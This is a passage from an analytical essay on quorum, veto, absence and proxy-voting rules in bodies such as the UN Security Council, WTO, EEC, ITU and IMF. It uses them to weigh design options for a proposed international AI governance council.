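Economists and political scientists have studied the incentive to stay away mainly in referendums. Many countries have a participation quorum, which makes a referendum valid only if enough of the electorate votes. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) showed in a model that, under such a quorum, opponents of a change who expect to be in the minority do better by not voting. They also found that participation quorums lowered turnout by more than ten percentage points in referendums held in EU countries between 1970 and 2007. The exact figure is uncertain because countries with these quorums may differ in other ways that affect turnout. But a laboratory experiment by the same researchers and Christoph Vanberg (2016) also found that quorums discouraged voting and encouraged boycotts.

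In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi (2010) modelled two camps that spend effort on getting their voters to the polls. They found a "quorum paradox", in which expected turnout would exceed the quorum only if the law did not impose it. Their model implies that a government that wants a certain turnout should set the quorum at less than half that level, because if one camp stays at home, the other has to reach the quorum by itself.

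An alternative is an approval quorum, which requires a minimum number of yes votes, such as Denmark's 40 percent rule for constitutional amendments. *Approval Quorums Dominate Participation Quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2015) compared approval and participation quorums in a model where nobody knows how many voters there are. In that model, a participation quorum could block a change that the rule's designer would have wanted, or let through one that the designer would not have wanted. An approval quorum avoided both errors.

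Herrera and Mattozzi, however, concluded that participation and approval quorums are essentially equivalent. Both conclusions are plausible. If all opponents stay at home, every vote cast is a yes, so a minimum turnout and an equal minimum of yes votes are the same requirement. The difference matters when opponents are unsure how many supporters will come. A no vote may help the proposal pass under a participation quorum, by supplying the missing attendance, but it can never do so under an approval quorum.

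Italy's referendums of June 2025 show how well a boycott can work. They needed a turnout of more than half the electorate, and parties in the governing coalition encouraged people not to vote. Only about 30 percent took part, so all five proposals failed, although most of those who voted supported them.

Opponents on a small council have the same incentive to stay away, but the size of the effect is different. Italian opponents could rely on millions of people who would not have voted anyway, whereas a council has only a few members to lose. But delegates usually know each other's positions, so opponents can work out exactly how many of them need to leave. Absent delegates are also easier to identify than citizens who boycott a referendum, who look the same as people who forgot to vote. A government that walks out has to answer to the other members at the next meeting. This may be why walkouts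 to break a quorum seem to be rare in treaty bodies.

### Remedies and their costs

Remote attendance helps members that cannot afford to travel or cannot get visas, as happened to several delegations in Lima. It has no effect on a boycott, since a government boycotting a meeting will not attend online either. The rules must state that members online count towards the quorum and what happens if one loses its connection before a vote. The body also needs a way to verify who is voting, and a council that discusses confidential details of AI models would have to secure every delegate's connection. The IWC met online in 2021 and dealt only with urgent matters, mainly its budget.

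If a second meeting has a lower quorum, a boycott can only delay a decision. India's Companies Act of 2013 uses this method for most shareholder meetings. If there is no quorum within half an hour, the company adjourns the meeting to the same day of the following week, and whoever attends then is a quorum. However, very few people may end up deciding. If the 15-seat council lowered its quorum from eight to five at the second meeting, three yes votes could be enough. Supporters of a weak proposal might even skip the first meeting to decide at the second. A week's delay is too long for an urgent order to pause a training run, but small delegations might not arrive in time if the delay were only one day.

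Counting the quorum only at the opening, as Gales did, stops members from breaking it in the middle of a session. An earlier draft amendment, which most IWC members supported, would have achieved much the same by letting the chair confirm the quorum before each vote and ignore later departures. Neither version prevents opponents from staying away before the count. Announcing the decision sessions in advance is fair to small delegations, but opponents then know which openings to miss. Members who leave for ordinary reasons no longer affect the count either, so a handful of people may take a decision at the end of a long session.

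An approval quorum requires only a minimum number of yes votes, so opponents gain nothing by leaving. The table compares these rules for a proposal with seven supporters, assuming that each rule also requires more yes votes than no votes. In the third column, 12 members attend the opening, and the five who do not support the proposal leave before the vote.

| Rule | Can the seven decide if all others stay away from the start? | Can they decide if the others leave before the vote? | Fewest yes votes that can decide, without abstentions |
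|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of eight, counted at the vote | No | No | 5 |
| Quorum of eight, fixed at the opening | No | Yes | 1 |
| Quorum of eight, then five at a second meeting | At the second meeting | At the second meeting | 3 |
| At least six yes votes, no quorum | Yes | Yes | 6 |

The approval quorum does best in this comparison, but it makes proposals harder to pass when their supporters are absent. A proposal with five votes in favour and none against would fail even if all 15 members attended and the other ten abstained. The rule also allows six like-minded members to meet alone and issue an order without hearing any objection. The council could reduce that risk by giving long notice and requiring that any written objections be circulated before the vote. A quorum for opening the debate would help less, because the six could satisfy a low quorum by themselves and opponents could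 block a high one by staying away.

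## When a member with a veto stays away

An approval quorum prevents opponents from blocking a decision by walking out. It does not help if the rules also require the agreement of a member who is absent. The rules may name this member, or they may require unanimity, which gives every member a veto.

A body can treat the absence of a veto holder as a refusal, so that the proposal fails. It can treat it as consent, on the view that a member with an objection would have come to make it. Or it can give the absence no meaning and require agreement only from the veto holders that vote. If one of the three absent members in the 15-seat council's example vote holds a veto, the result depends on both the meaning of its absence and the denominator:

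| Meaning of the absence | Yes votes | Majority of votes cast | Majority of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 7 | Fails | Fails |
| Nothing | 7 | Passes (7 of 10) | Fails |
| Consent, counted as a yes vote | 8 | Passes (8 of 11) | Passes (8 of 15) |

### The wording of Article 27(3)

Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine yes votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Until an amendment took effect in 1965, the Council had 11 members and needed seven yes votes.

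To concur is to agree, so a literal reading requires a yes vote from all five permanent members. The French and Spanish texts, which have equal legal force, support this reading more clearly than the English. Both refer to the votes of "all" the permanent members, and the Spanish adds that the votes must be affirmative. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, an update to their handbook on the Council's procedure, note that the future permanent members gave the same impression at the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter. But in private, these governments were still debating what effect a voluntary abstention would have.

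The Security Council soon established in practice that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. In April 1946 the Soviet representative abstained on a resolution about Spain, explaining that a no vote would block it. When the United Kingdom abstained on Indonesia in August 1947, the Council's president said that "concurring votes" meant the votes of the permanent members who took part, and no member challenged him. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a record of the Council's early practice, counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained.

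Some governments thought this practice rewrote the Charter. According to *Abstention and Absence of a Permanent Member* (1950), Argentina's representative called such an abstention a "hidden veto" and argued that the Council would in effect amend the Charter by ignoring it.

### The Soviet absence of 1950

In January 1950 the Soviet Union proposed that the Council exclude the representative of the Republic of China, whose government had fled to Taiwan after losing the civil war to the Communists. The Council refused, and the Soviet representative stayed away until 1 August. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June, so the Council dealt with the invasion without him. The votes below come from the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950*:

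| Date | What the resolution did | Yes | No | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Called for an end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 27 June | Recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 July | Asked members to put their forces under a command led by the United States | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, made two objections to the resolution of 27 June. He said the Taiwan government's representative had no right to vote for China, which left only six valid yes votes. He also said the resolution lacked the concurring votes of two permanent members, the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China, because both were absent. The first objection would have defeated the resolutions of 27 June and 7 July, which each had exactly the seven votes they needed. But the resolution of 25 June would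 still have had eight, so only the objection about absence could defeat all three.

Other members replied that an absence was not a vote against, and that the Council by then routinely treated absence like abstention. They added that all the permanent members present had agreed, and that only the Council could decide who represented China.

There were precedents for these replies, but they were weak. When the Soviet representative walked out over Iran in 1946, members defended the Council's decisions on several grounds, including that they were merely procedural. A better precedent came only a few months before the replies, in March and April 1950, when the Council adopted a resolution on Kashmir and appointed a mediator there. Both decisions passed by eight votes, with two abstentions and the Soviet Union absent, according to the Council's annual report.

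*Abstention and Absence of a Permanent Member* lists 51 of the UN's 59 members as having supported the June resolutions on Korea or acted on them by the end of July. Poland maintained that the resolution of 27 June was only a non-binding opinion of six members. The broad support meant that the Soviet objection had little practical effect, but it did not settle the legal argument.

By boycotting the Council, the Soviet Union had lost its chance to veto military action against its ally. Its representative returned on 1 August, when it was his turn to preside, and the Council adopted no resolutions that month. On 6 September he vetoed a draft resolution on Korea that had nine votes in favour, and the Soviet Union cast two more vetoes by the end of November. The other members looked for a way round the veto, and in November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution,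 under which it can recommend collective action if a veto prevents the Council from acting.

### The Namibia opinion

The International Court of Justice considered the meaning of "concurring votes" two decades later. The Security Council had asked the Court about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained.

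The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually known as the Namibia opinion. It began from the presumption that a resolution is valid if a properly constituted UN body passes it under its own rules and the president declares it adopted. It then noted that the Security Council's presidents and members, including the permanent ones, had long agreed that a voluntary abstention does not block a resolution. The Council had continued this practice after the UN Charter was amended in 1965, and UN members had generally accepted it. The Court added that to stop a resolution, a permanent member "has only to cast a negative vote".

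That last remark seems to apply to absence too. A permanent member that stays away could have come and voted no, so it has given up its veto by choice. Article 28 of the Charter supports this argument because it requires every Council member to have a representative at the UN's headquarters at all times. A member that stays away in breach of this duty has a weak case for saying that its absence should block a decision.

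But the Court referred only to voluntary abstention, and it relied mainly on a consistent practice that the permanent members had accepted. The permanent member that was absent in 1950 had protested. An absence can also be involuntary, for instance if the host country refuses a visa, or if a government collapses and rival delegations claim the seat. In those cases the member could not simply have attended and voted no.

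A member of the UN Security Council can attend a meeting but take no part in the vote, which is different from abstaining. In *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case*, Sievers and Daws (2024) report that the Council established early on that a permanent member's non-participation does not block a resolution. The People's Republic of China stayed out of 73 votes in the ten years after it took over the Chinese seat in 1971. A permanent member can stay out of a vote to show firm opposition without using its veto.

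In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference without a yes vote from any permanent member. The ten elected members voted in favour, four permanent members abstained and China did not take part in the vote. This would have been impossible before 1965, when there were only six elected members and a resolution needed seven votes.

A permanent member that deliberately stayed away today almost certainly could not block a resolution. This conclusion rests more on the Council's practice than on the Namibia opinion, and it is much less certain for an involuntary absence. A new body could avoid the dispute over what "concurring" means by stating in its treaty that a proposal fails when a named member votes against it.

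### Consensus at the World Trade Organization

The agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) is clearer. A WTO body decides by consensus if no member "present at the meeting when the decision is taken" formally objects. Every member therefore has a veto, but can use it only by attending and objecting openly.

Other organisations use the word "consensus" differently. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, notes that the chair at the International Monetary Fund ascertains "a sense of the meeting" instead of holding a formal vote. A single objection may not be enough to block a decision there. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, states could vote on the text only after deciding, by a two-thirds majority, that all efforts at consensus had failed.

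The WTO agreement lets members vote on most questions if they cannot reach consensus, generally by simple majority with one vote each, but they almost never do. Small states could outvote the large ones if they voted together. Consensus takes away that advantage and gives each of them a veto instead, which a state can use only at meetings it attends. Small missions have to choose between committees that meet at the same time, and some WTO members have no mission in Geneva.

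The WTO's quorum gives absent members little protection. It is a simple majority of the 166 members, or 84, so a meeting could adopt a decision by consensus with 82 members absent. Chairs do not usually count the members present, so fewer than 84 may be there.

To take part in a meeting, a member must send a delegate and give them instructions. Larger members often negotiate a draft in small groups before the full meeting. A small state that objects at the full meeting may then be holding up a deal that everyone else wants, perhaps including a government that gives it aid. It can ask a friendly delegation to object instead, but that delegation must then make the objection its own and take the blame.

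A rule that let members object in writing before a meeting would help small states, but large members could also use it to block decisions without sending anyone to defend the objection. The WTO would also find it hard to change its rules, because its members would seek consensus on the change. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) recommended improving how members apply the existing rules before trying to rewrite them.

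### France's empty chair

The Soviet boycott failed because the Security Council could act without the Soviet Union. France was more successful in the six-member European Economic Community. In June 1965, talks on financing the common farm policy broke down. France opposed a plan to give the Community its own revenue and its parliament more power over the budget. It also objected to the Council of Ministers taking more decisions by qualified majority from January 1966. France withdrew its permanent representative from Brussels and stayed away from Council meetings for about seven months.

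The other five kept meeting, and the treaty allowed them to take some decisions. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes for a qualified majority. Without France, the five had 13 votes, so they could pass a measure even if Luxembourg opposed it, but not if any other state did.

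France's absence was a bigger obstacle where the treaty required unanimity. A member's abstention did not prevent a unanimous decision if the member was "present in person or represented", a rule that today's EU treaties keep. An absent member was neither, so on the natural reading France could block a decision by staying away. In the Security Council fifteen years earlier, the absence of a member with a veto had not blocked decisions.

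The other five members kept mostly to routine business and did not use their majority to settle the dispute. They handled some urgent matters in writing, with France's agreement, and in October they appealed to France to return. Pressure was also growing within France, where farmers feared for the common farm policy and President de Gaulle failed to win re-election in the first round in December.

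The six ended the boycott in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise. They agreed that when very important national interests were at stake, the Council would try for a reasonable time to find a solution that all could accept. France added that discussion must then continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement.

The treaty did not change, but for years governments avoided outvoting a state that claimed a very important interest. France had in effect gained a veto by refusing to attend. The veto worked only while the other governments respected it. In 1982 they outvoted the United Kingdom when it invoked the compromise to stop an increase in farm prices.

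A rule that gives absent members no veto might not have changed much when France boycotted the European Economic Community's Council in 1965. The other five members could have passed more measures, but they wanted France back because a common market without it made little sense. An AI council might be in the same position if one of the few countries with frontier developers walked out.

### The empty seats of the Appellate Body

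A member can also paralyse an institution by attending every meeting and blocking appointments to the institution's seats. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats, and each appeal requires three members. Appellate Body members serve four-year terms, renewable once. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, appoints them by consensus, and its rules do not provide for a vote if consensus fails.

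The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and missing its deadlines. It blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016, and from 2017 it blocked every attempt to fill vacancies. When two terms expired on 10 December 2019, only one member was left, too few to hear a new appeal. That member's term ended in November 2020. In 2025 all seven seats were still empty, and the United States was still blocking a proposal by 130 WTO members to start the selection process.

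WTO panels still hear disputes, but the WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore prevent the ruling's adoption by appealing to a body with no members. In 2020 the EU, China and others set up an arbitration procedure to handle appeals in disputes among themselves. It covers more than 50 WTO members, counting each EU state, but not the United States.

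Requiring the United States to attend and object did not help, because it was willing to do both at every meeting. Letting members stay in office until their successors arrived, as judges of the International Court of Justice do, would have been a better safeguard. An AI council could use the same rule for its inspectors and for any panel that hears appeals against its orders. Otherwise a government without the votes to stop inspections could still end them by blocking the appointment of every new inspector.

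### Casting a veto or giving consent

A body that gives some members a veto, as some draft AI agreements would, can require the holder to vote against a proposal in person, or it can require the holder's positive consent. If a proposal has enough votes from the other members, the two rules give these results:

| What the veto holder does | Veto must be cast in person | Positive consent required |
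|---|---|---|
| Attends and votes no | Fails | Fails |
| Attends and abstains | Passes | Fails |
| Is absent but opposed | Passes | Fails |
| Is absent but in favour | Passes | Fails |

Suppose a veto holder misses one meeting in 20 and opposes one proposal in ten, and that its absences are unrelated to its opposition. If it must cast its veto in person, 0.5 percent of proposals pass even though it opposes them. If its consent is required, 4.5 percent fail because it is absent, even though it does not oppose them. The difference grows with the number of holders. If five holders each miss one meeting in 20 independently, at least one is missing from 23 percent of meetings, and a council that needs the consent of all five can decide nothing at those meetings. Under the in-person rule, the share of proposals that pass against a holder's wishes is probably even smaller than this example suggests,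 because a government will make more effort to attend when it wants to stop something.

A consent requirement makes joining safer for a government that distrusts the body, because the other members cannot adopt something it opposes if it accidentally misses a vote. This may help bring in a reluctant power such as the United States, which has opposed global governance of AI. However, other states have less reason to join a body that one government can block by staying away.

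The in-person rule also helps reluctant governments, because a veto holder can abstain and let a measure through without endorsing it. Abstaining may be easier to defend at home than a yes vote or a veto. The permanent members of the Security Council have often done this. If the Council had required them all to vote yes, the 64 decisions of 1946 to 1954 would have failed unless the abstaining members had been willing to support them.

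A member that must be present to cast its veto has a strong reason to send a delegate, as the Soviet Union learned in 1950. If decisions instead require its consent, it can block all of them by staying away, with no consequence except annoying the other members. It also has less reason to negotiate, because the others cannot act without it.

Positive consent makes the most sense when a decision cannot work without the veto holder's cooperation. The Korean resolutions did not depend on Soviet help, because other governments supplied the troops. But if the AI council ordered an American developer to pause a training run while the United States was absent, the order might be valid and still have no effect, because only the American government could enforce it. Requiring that government's consent would at least show in advance whether it intended to enforce the order. However, the council could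 then never adopt an order that government opposed, even when every other member thought the danger serious.

For most decisions, a veto should count only if the holder expressly casts it, but the holder should be able to do so remotely. A government whose delegate is ill or has no visa could then vote no over a secure connection before voting closes, but a boycott alone would not block a decision. The treaty should also specify who may cast the veto and who decides if two delegations claim the same seat, since a dispute over China's seat caused the Soviet boycott of the UN Security Council in 1950. For an urgent pause order, the time allowed for a remote veto could be a few hours if each holder keeps an official on call.

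## Who may vote for an absent member

Members without a veto may also need to vote remotely or have someone else vote for them. Bodies can arrange this in five ways, which differ in how much control the absent member keeps.

An absent member can rely on an alternate or give another member its proxy. If the proxy is directed, the absent member fixes the vote and the holder only delivers it, and if it is discretionary, the holder chooses. A postal or electronic ballot comes from the absent member itself. Under a standing delegation, one person or organisation votes for a whole group of members, often for years. The usual arrangements are:

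| Method | Who appoints | How long it lasts | How it ends early | Effect on the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | The member or its representative | Usually the representative's term | Whoever made the appointment replaces the alternate | The alternate counts as present |
| Directed proxy | The absent member, with instructions | One vote or one meeting | The member withdraws it or turns up | Counts only if the rules include represented members |
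| Discretionary proxy | The absent member, without instructions | One meeting or a whole conference | The member withdraws it or turns up | Counts only if the rules include represented members |
| Postal or electronic ballot | Nobody | One vote | The member changes its vote, if the rules allow this | Returned ballots can replace attendance |
| Standing delegation | A group of members, or a treaty | A fixed term, or as long as the treaty applies | Often it cannot | The whole group usually counts |

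Many rules lack a procedure for withdrawing a proxy. A new body should make a proxy lapse when the member that gave it joins the meeting, because otherwise two delegates could claim the same vote.

### Proxies at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, has unusually detailed rules on proxies. ITU's *Information note on the delegation of voting rights at WTDC-22* reproduces them from the ITU convention. A state that cannot send a delegation to a conference "for exceptional reasons" can sign a transfer of powers, which lets another state's delegation vote for it. A delegation that will miss some meetings can sign a transfer of vote for those meetings.

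For the 2026 conference in Doha, ITU's *Participation* required a transfer of powers to be made in an original document signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. The head of a delegation could sign a transfer of vote and send it by email. A proxy received during the conference would normally take effect only at the next scheduled plenary session. States that took part only online did not count as present and could vote only through a transfer of powers.

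A delegation may cast only one proxy vote, so it receives at most two ballot papers, according to ITU's *Information note on the delegation of voting rights at WTDC-25*. It may accept several proxies, but it must tell the secretariat which one it will use. If five states give their votes to the same neighbour, four of those votes are lost. The limit prevents one government from collecting votes, but it disadvantages small states that trust the same partner.

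The ITU's model forms give the proxy holder the power to vote but contain no instructions on how to vote. A government can send instructions privately, but it may be unable to check whether the holder followed them. Elections are by secret ballot under the *General Rules*, so the absent government has to rely on the holder's account. The holder also has no right to speak on the absent state's behalf.

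A state does not need a vote of its own to hold a transfer of powers. A state that the ITU has suspended over unpaid dues can still cast another state's vote this way, although it cannot receive a transfer of vote. If an AI council copied this rule, a government barred from voting on a decision about one of its own companies might still cast another state's vote on it.

A decision is valid only if more than half of the accredited delegations with voting rights are "present or represented". A delegation that has transferred its vote for the meeting therefore counts towards the quorum. The wording is less clear for a state that sent no delegation, because it may have no accredited delegation to count.

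### One extra vote, or none

Under Article 239 of the treaty (European Union, 2016), a member of the Council of the European Union may vote on behalf of "not more than one other member". Fourteen ministers, the Council's quorum, could therefore cast all 27 votes. A minister who cannot attend usually sends a junior minister or an ambassador. The Council's former rules (Council of the European Union, 2000) treated sending a substitute separately from delegating a vote.

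When the Council must decide unanimously, an absent minister who has not arranged a proxy may hold up a decision by accident. A minister who has no objection can avoid this by having a colleague abstain for them, because an abstention by a represented member does not block the decision. France could have used a proxy in 1965 but stayed away to obstruct the Council.

Other bodies forbid proxies. At the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a delegate may "represent, and vote in the name of, one State only" (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024). *Voting rights in treaties*, the source for this rule, is a comparison of treaty clauses by an advocacy group that criticises the EU's special voting rights. Several WIPO treaties also allow each state to vote only in its own name. Banning proxies stops large members from collecting votes, but it leaves a state that cannot send anybody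 without a vote.

Even so, a government can hire an outsider as its own delegate. The South African-born writer Lyall Watson represented the Seychelles at the International Whaling Commission from 1978 to 1982. In 1979 the Seychelles successfully proposed a whale sanctuary in the Indian Ocean. Hiring a delegate gives a small state a voice in the debate as well as a vote, whereas an ITU proxy gives it only a vote.

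### Ballots from the capital

A remote ballot avoids the risk that a proxy holder ignores the absent member's wishes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses such ballots for its highest body, the Board of Governors. According to Mountford, in *Studies of IMF Governance*, almost all governors are finance ministers, heads of central banks or officials of similar rank, who cannot meet whenever a question comes up. When the IMF wanted to let some directors have a second alternate, its executive board asked the governors to vote without a meeting, according to the IMF resolution. Under the IMF's by-laws, such a vote is valid only if a majority of governors reply and those who reply hold at least two thirds of the votes, the same quorum as for a meeting.

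The Riyadh Design Law Treaty, which WIPO's members adopted in 2024, lets absent states vote in writing after a meeting that too few members attended. Its assembly has a quorum of half the member states. If fewer than half but at least a third attend, the assembly can still take decisions, though most are provisional. WIPO's secretariat then asks the absent states to vote or abstain in writing within three months. A provisional decision takes effect if enough of them reply to make up the missing quorum and the proposal still has two thirds of the votes cast.

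Suppose the 15-seat council adopted this procedure with a quorum of eight. Five members attend and vote four to one for an order, so three absent members have to reply to reach the quorum. If one votes yes, one votes no and one abstains, the vote is five to two and the order takes effect. If one votes yes and two vote no, the order fails with 62.5 percent support. If all ten absent members ignore the letter, the order fails for lack of a quorum.

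Three months is much too long to wait for a vote on an order to pause a training run, but an electronic ballot could close within hours. Members that vote remotely may not have heard the debate, and a delegation in the room might amend the proposal after the remote members have voted. The body therefore has to finalize the text before the ballot opens or ask everyone to vote again.

### Directors who vote for many countries

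The IMF has 191 members but only 25 executive directors, who run its daily business. The United States, Japan and China each have their own director, while most countries belong to a constituency, a group that elects one director. The World Bank has a similar board. Under an IMF amendment reproduced in an Indonesian regulation, *Peraturan Presiden No 89 Tahun 2012* (2012), each director casts, "as a unit", the votes that counted towards his election.

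An IMF executive director who represents a group of countries, called a constituency, cannot split its votes when the members disagree. The IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) shows that in April 2017 Anthony De Lannoy cast the votes of a constituency that included Belgium, with 65,571 votes, Israel, with 20,673, and Montenegro, with 2,069. If Israel had opposed a loan that the others supported, he could have reported its objection to the board but could not have cast its votes against the loan.

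Block votes can let a minority of members pass a decision. Suppose the 15-seat council had five directors, each elected by a group of three members and bound to cast all three votes as the group's majority wished. An order favoured by only six members, two in each of three groups, would pass by nine votes to six. IMF directors have more freedom, because the Fund's rules do not require them to follow their constituents' instructions.

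A constituency's members elect their director every two years and cannot recall that director before the next election. If a member's quota (its financial share in the Fund) changes between elections, the director's votes change by the same amount, as the IMF's *Adjustment of Quota and Voting Power* records. A dissatisfied country can join another constituency. Countries have often moved to get a better post for one of their officials, so not every move reflects a disagreement about policy.

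Each IMF director appoints an alternate with "full power to act for him when he is not present", according to the fund's *Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*. The alternate may attend alongside the director but cannot vote then. Directors elected by seven or more members can have a second alternate, which helps large constituencies with their workload. Governors also have alternates. Under the original articles, as the United Nations printed them, each member appointed a governor and an alternate for five years and could replace either at any time.

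An alternate can also vote while a director's seat is vacant. In April 2017 the United States had no executive director at the IMF, but its alternate, Sunil Sabharwal, could cast its 16.53 percent of the votes. Some board decisions, such as selling the IMF's gold, need 85 percent of all votes. Without an alternate, the other directors would have had only 83.47 percent, too few to approve a sale.

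The World Bank's quorum is a majority of directors holding at least half of the total votes. When a director attends, the votes of every country in that director's constituency count toward the quorum. A small state with one official in Washington, or none, is therefore counted without sending anyone to the meeting, though it may not have much influence on how its votes are cast.

### Regional organisations

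EU member states have transferred some of their powers to the EU, and on those subjects the EU may be the only party able to negotiate and vote. Many treaties therefore let a regional organisation vote in place of its members. Rooney (2022) argues that several rules of EU law together both enable the EU to participate in international organisations and exclude action by its member states.

Under the usual treaty clause, the organisation has as many votes as it has member states that are parties to the treaty. It may not vote if any of them votes separately. One EU delegate can therefore cast up to 27 votes even if no member state has sent anybody. But treaties differ:

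| Treaty or body | Votes of a regional organisation |
|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (2015) and WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | One for each member state that is a party |
| Washington Treaty on integrated circuits (1989) | One for each member state that is a party and is present at the vote |
| Hague Conference on Private International Law (2005 statute) | One for each member state that has transferred the relevant powers, has a vote and has registered for the meeting |
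| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | One for each member state entitled to vote in the meeting |
| Convention on Antarctic marine living resources (1980) | One |
| Common Fund for Commodities (1980) | None |

The FAO, the UN agency for food and farming, requires the EU or its member states to declare before a meeting which of them will vote on each agenda item. According to the FAO's *Guide on Conduct of Plenary Meetings* (2001), a regional organisation cannot vote on the budget or in elections. If it may vote on an item, it counts towards the quorum once for each of its member states entitled to vote. Under the Riyadh treaty, only states count towards the quorum.

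Whether the EU's member states must be present matters most when many other parties are absent. Suppose a treaty has 130 parties, including all 27 EU states, and its decisions need three quarters of the votes cast. If everybody votes and only the EU is opposed, support is 103 out of 130, or 79 percent, and the proposal passes. If 23 of the other parties are absent, support drops to 80 out of 107, just under 75 percent, and the EU can block the proposal alone. If only EU states with a delegate in the room counted, and 15 had sent one, support would instead be 80 out of 95, or 84 percent, and the proposal would pass.

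### The dispute over presence in recent treaties

Negotiators have disagreed about this clause in at least three recent sets of talks. At the conference that adopted the Riyadh treaty in November 2024, the EU proposed that it cast votes for all its member states, even those that had not joined the treaty. Schouten and colleagues report that the other governments rejected this, but the EU obtained a vote for each member state that joins, whether or not that state attends.

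The EU's proposal responded to a problem with clauses that give it one vote for each member state that is a party to the treaty. When the EU alone has the power to join a treaty, such a clause can leave it with far fewer than 27 votes. For example, the EU joined WIPO's Marrakesh Treaty, which helps blind people obtain books in accessible formats, on behalf of its member states, and none of them joined separately. Read literally, the treaty's clause gives the EU no votes, although Schouten and colleagues say that in practice it has one.

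A November 2024 draft of the WHO Pandemic Agreement would have limited voting to parties "duly accredited and present during the voting". The EU reportedly threatened to walk out over this. The final 2025 agreement has the usual clause, with no requirement to be present. In the plastics treaty negotiations, the chair's text of December 2024 put a similar requirement in square brackets because governments had not agreed on it. The EU responded with *Art. 25 Right to vote*, a list of clauses from 22 existing agreements, none of which requires its member states to be present. The list shows that the EU's position is the usual one, but it omits the Washington Treaty, which has a presence requirement and never entered into force.

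Critics of the clause fairly object that it treats states unequally, since a small African or Pacific state has to pay for a delegate to have any vote, while an EU state without a delegate still adds one to the EU's total. Schouten and colleagues also note that EU governments sometimes disagree on matters they could otherwise vote on separately. In 2019 Italy introduced a WHO resolution on the transparency of medicine prices, but Germany and Hungary refused to join the consensus. A single delegate casting 27 votes would have concealed that division.

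The EU's best argument is that a presence requirement would make 27 delegations attend meetings where EU law may prevent them from voting. This would cost money without adding any independent opinions. Requiring accreditation is a reasonable compromise. Each state would have to show some interest by naming a delegate for the conference, but the bloc would not lose a vote if that delegate was at another meeting.

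A council for AI would face this dispute too, because the EU has its own AI law. If the EU and several member states held seats, the council's treaty would have to specify which of them votes on each subject. Under the standard clause, a member state that wants to vote differently from the rest cannot cast its own vote when the EU is voting.

### What the theory of delegated voting predicts

*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2017) studies whether delegation brings a decision closer to what everyone would have chosen. In its model, only a few people vote. Each person's position is a point, for example on a line from strict to lenient, and everyone who stays away gives their vote to the nearest active voter.

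Suppose the five members of a council want AI developers inspected every one, two, three, eight and nine months respectively, and the council adopts the median (the middle position). If all five vote, the result is three months. If the members who want two and three months are absent, the result is eight months, which is five months from the full council's choice. If those two instead give their votes to the member present whose preference is closest to theirs, the member who wants monthly inspections casts three of the five votes. The result is then one month, which is two months from the full council's choice.

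When voters' positions lie on a line and each absent voter delegates to the nearest active voter, proxy voting always selects the active voter closest to the median of the whole population. This is because the median voter delegates to that person, and everyone to the left or right of the median delegates either to the same person or to someone further out on their own side. For sets of many yes-or-no questions, Cohensius and colleagues found that proxies helped when there were too few active voters to represent everyone well.

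The result depends on absent members choosing the proxy holder that agrees with them most. A small state may instead give its proxy to a lender, a military ally or the only neighbour with a delegation. If the two absent members in the example gave their votes to the member that wants nine months, the median would be nine.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, studied votes on questions with a right answer, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Voters could pass on their own votes and any they had received, but only to acquaintances who were better informed by a fixed margin. Even so, the researchers proved that if a method based only on what voters know about their acquaintances makes some large groups more accurate than direct voting, it makes other groups less accurate.

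Delegation can make decisions less accurate because it reduces the number of independent opinions. Suppose the council has 14 members who are each right 60 percent of the time and an expert member who is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If everyone votes, the majority is right 80 percent of the time. If everyone delegates to the expert, the council is right 70 percent of the time. If three absent members give the expert their proxies, it is right 77 percent of the time, about the same as if the other 12 had voted without them and settled ties by tossing a coin. In this example, a remote ballot is better than a proxy, even though the expert is right more often than the absent members.

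Kahng and colleagues also designed a method that does improve on direct voting under mild assumptions. It coordinates delegation across the whole group and limits how many votes one person can collect. Later evidence is mixed. *Liquid Democracy* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people delegated too often and did worse than when everyone voted directly. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) proves that no voter is likely to collect too many votes under more realistic patterns of delegation, and the behaviour of 168 participants in six experiments fitted those patterns.

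These models assume a large group with a common interest in finding the truth. Governments on an AI council would also have commercial and military interests, and with 15 members a few proxies are enough to concentrate power. The results are more useful for a scientific panel than for a council that decides whose training run to stop.

### Two members collect proxies

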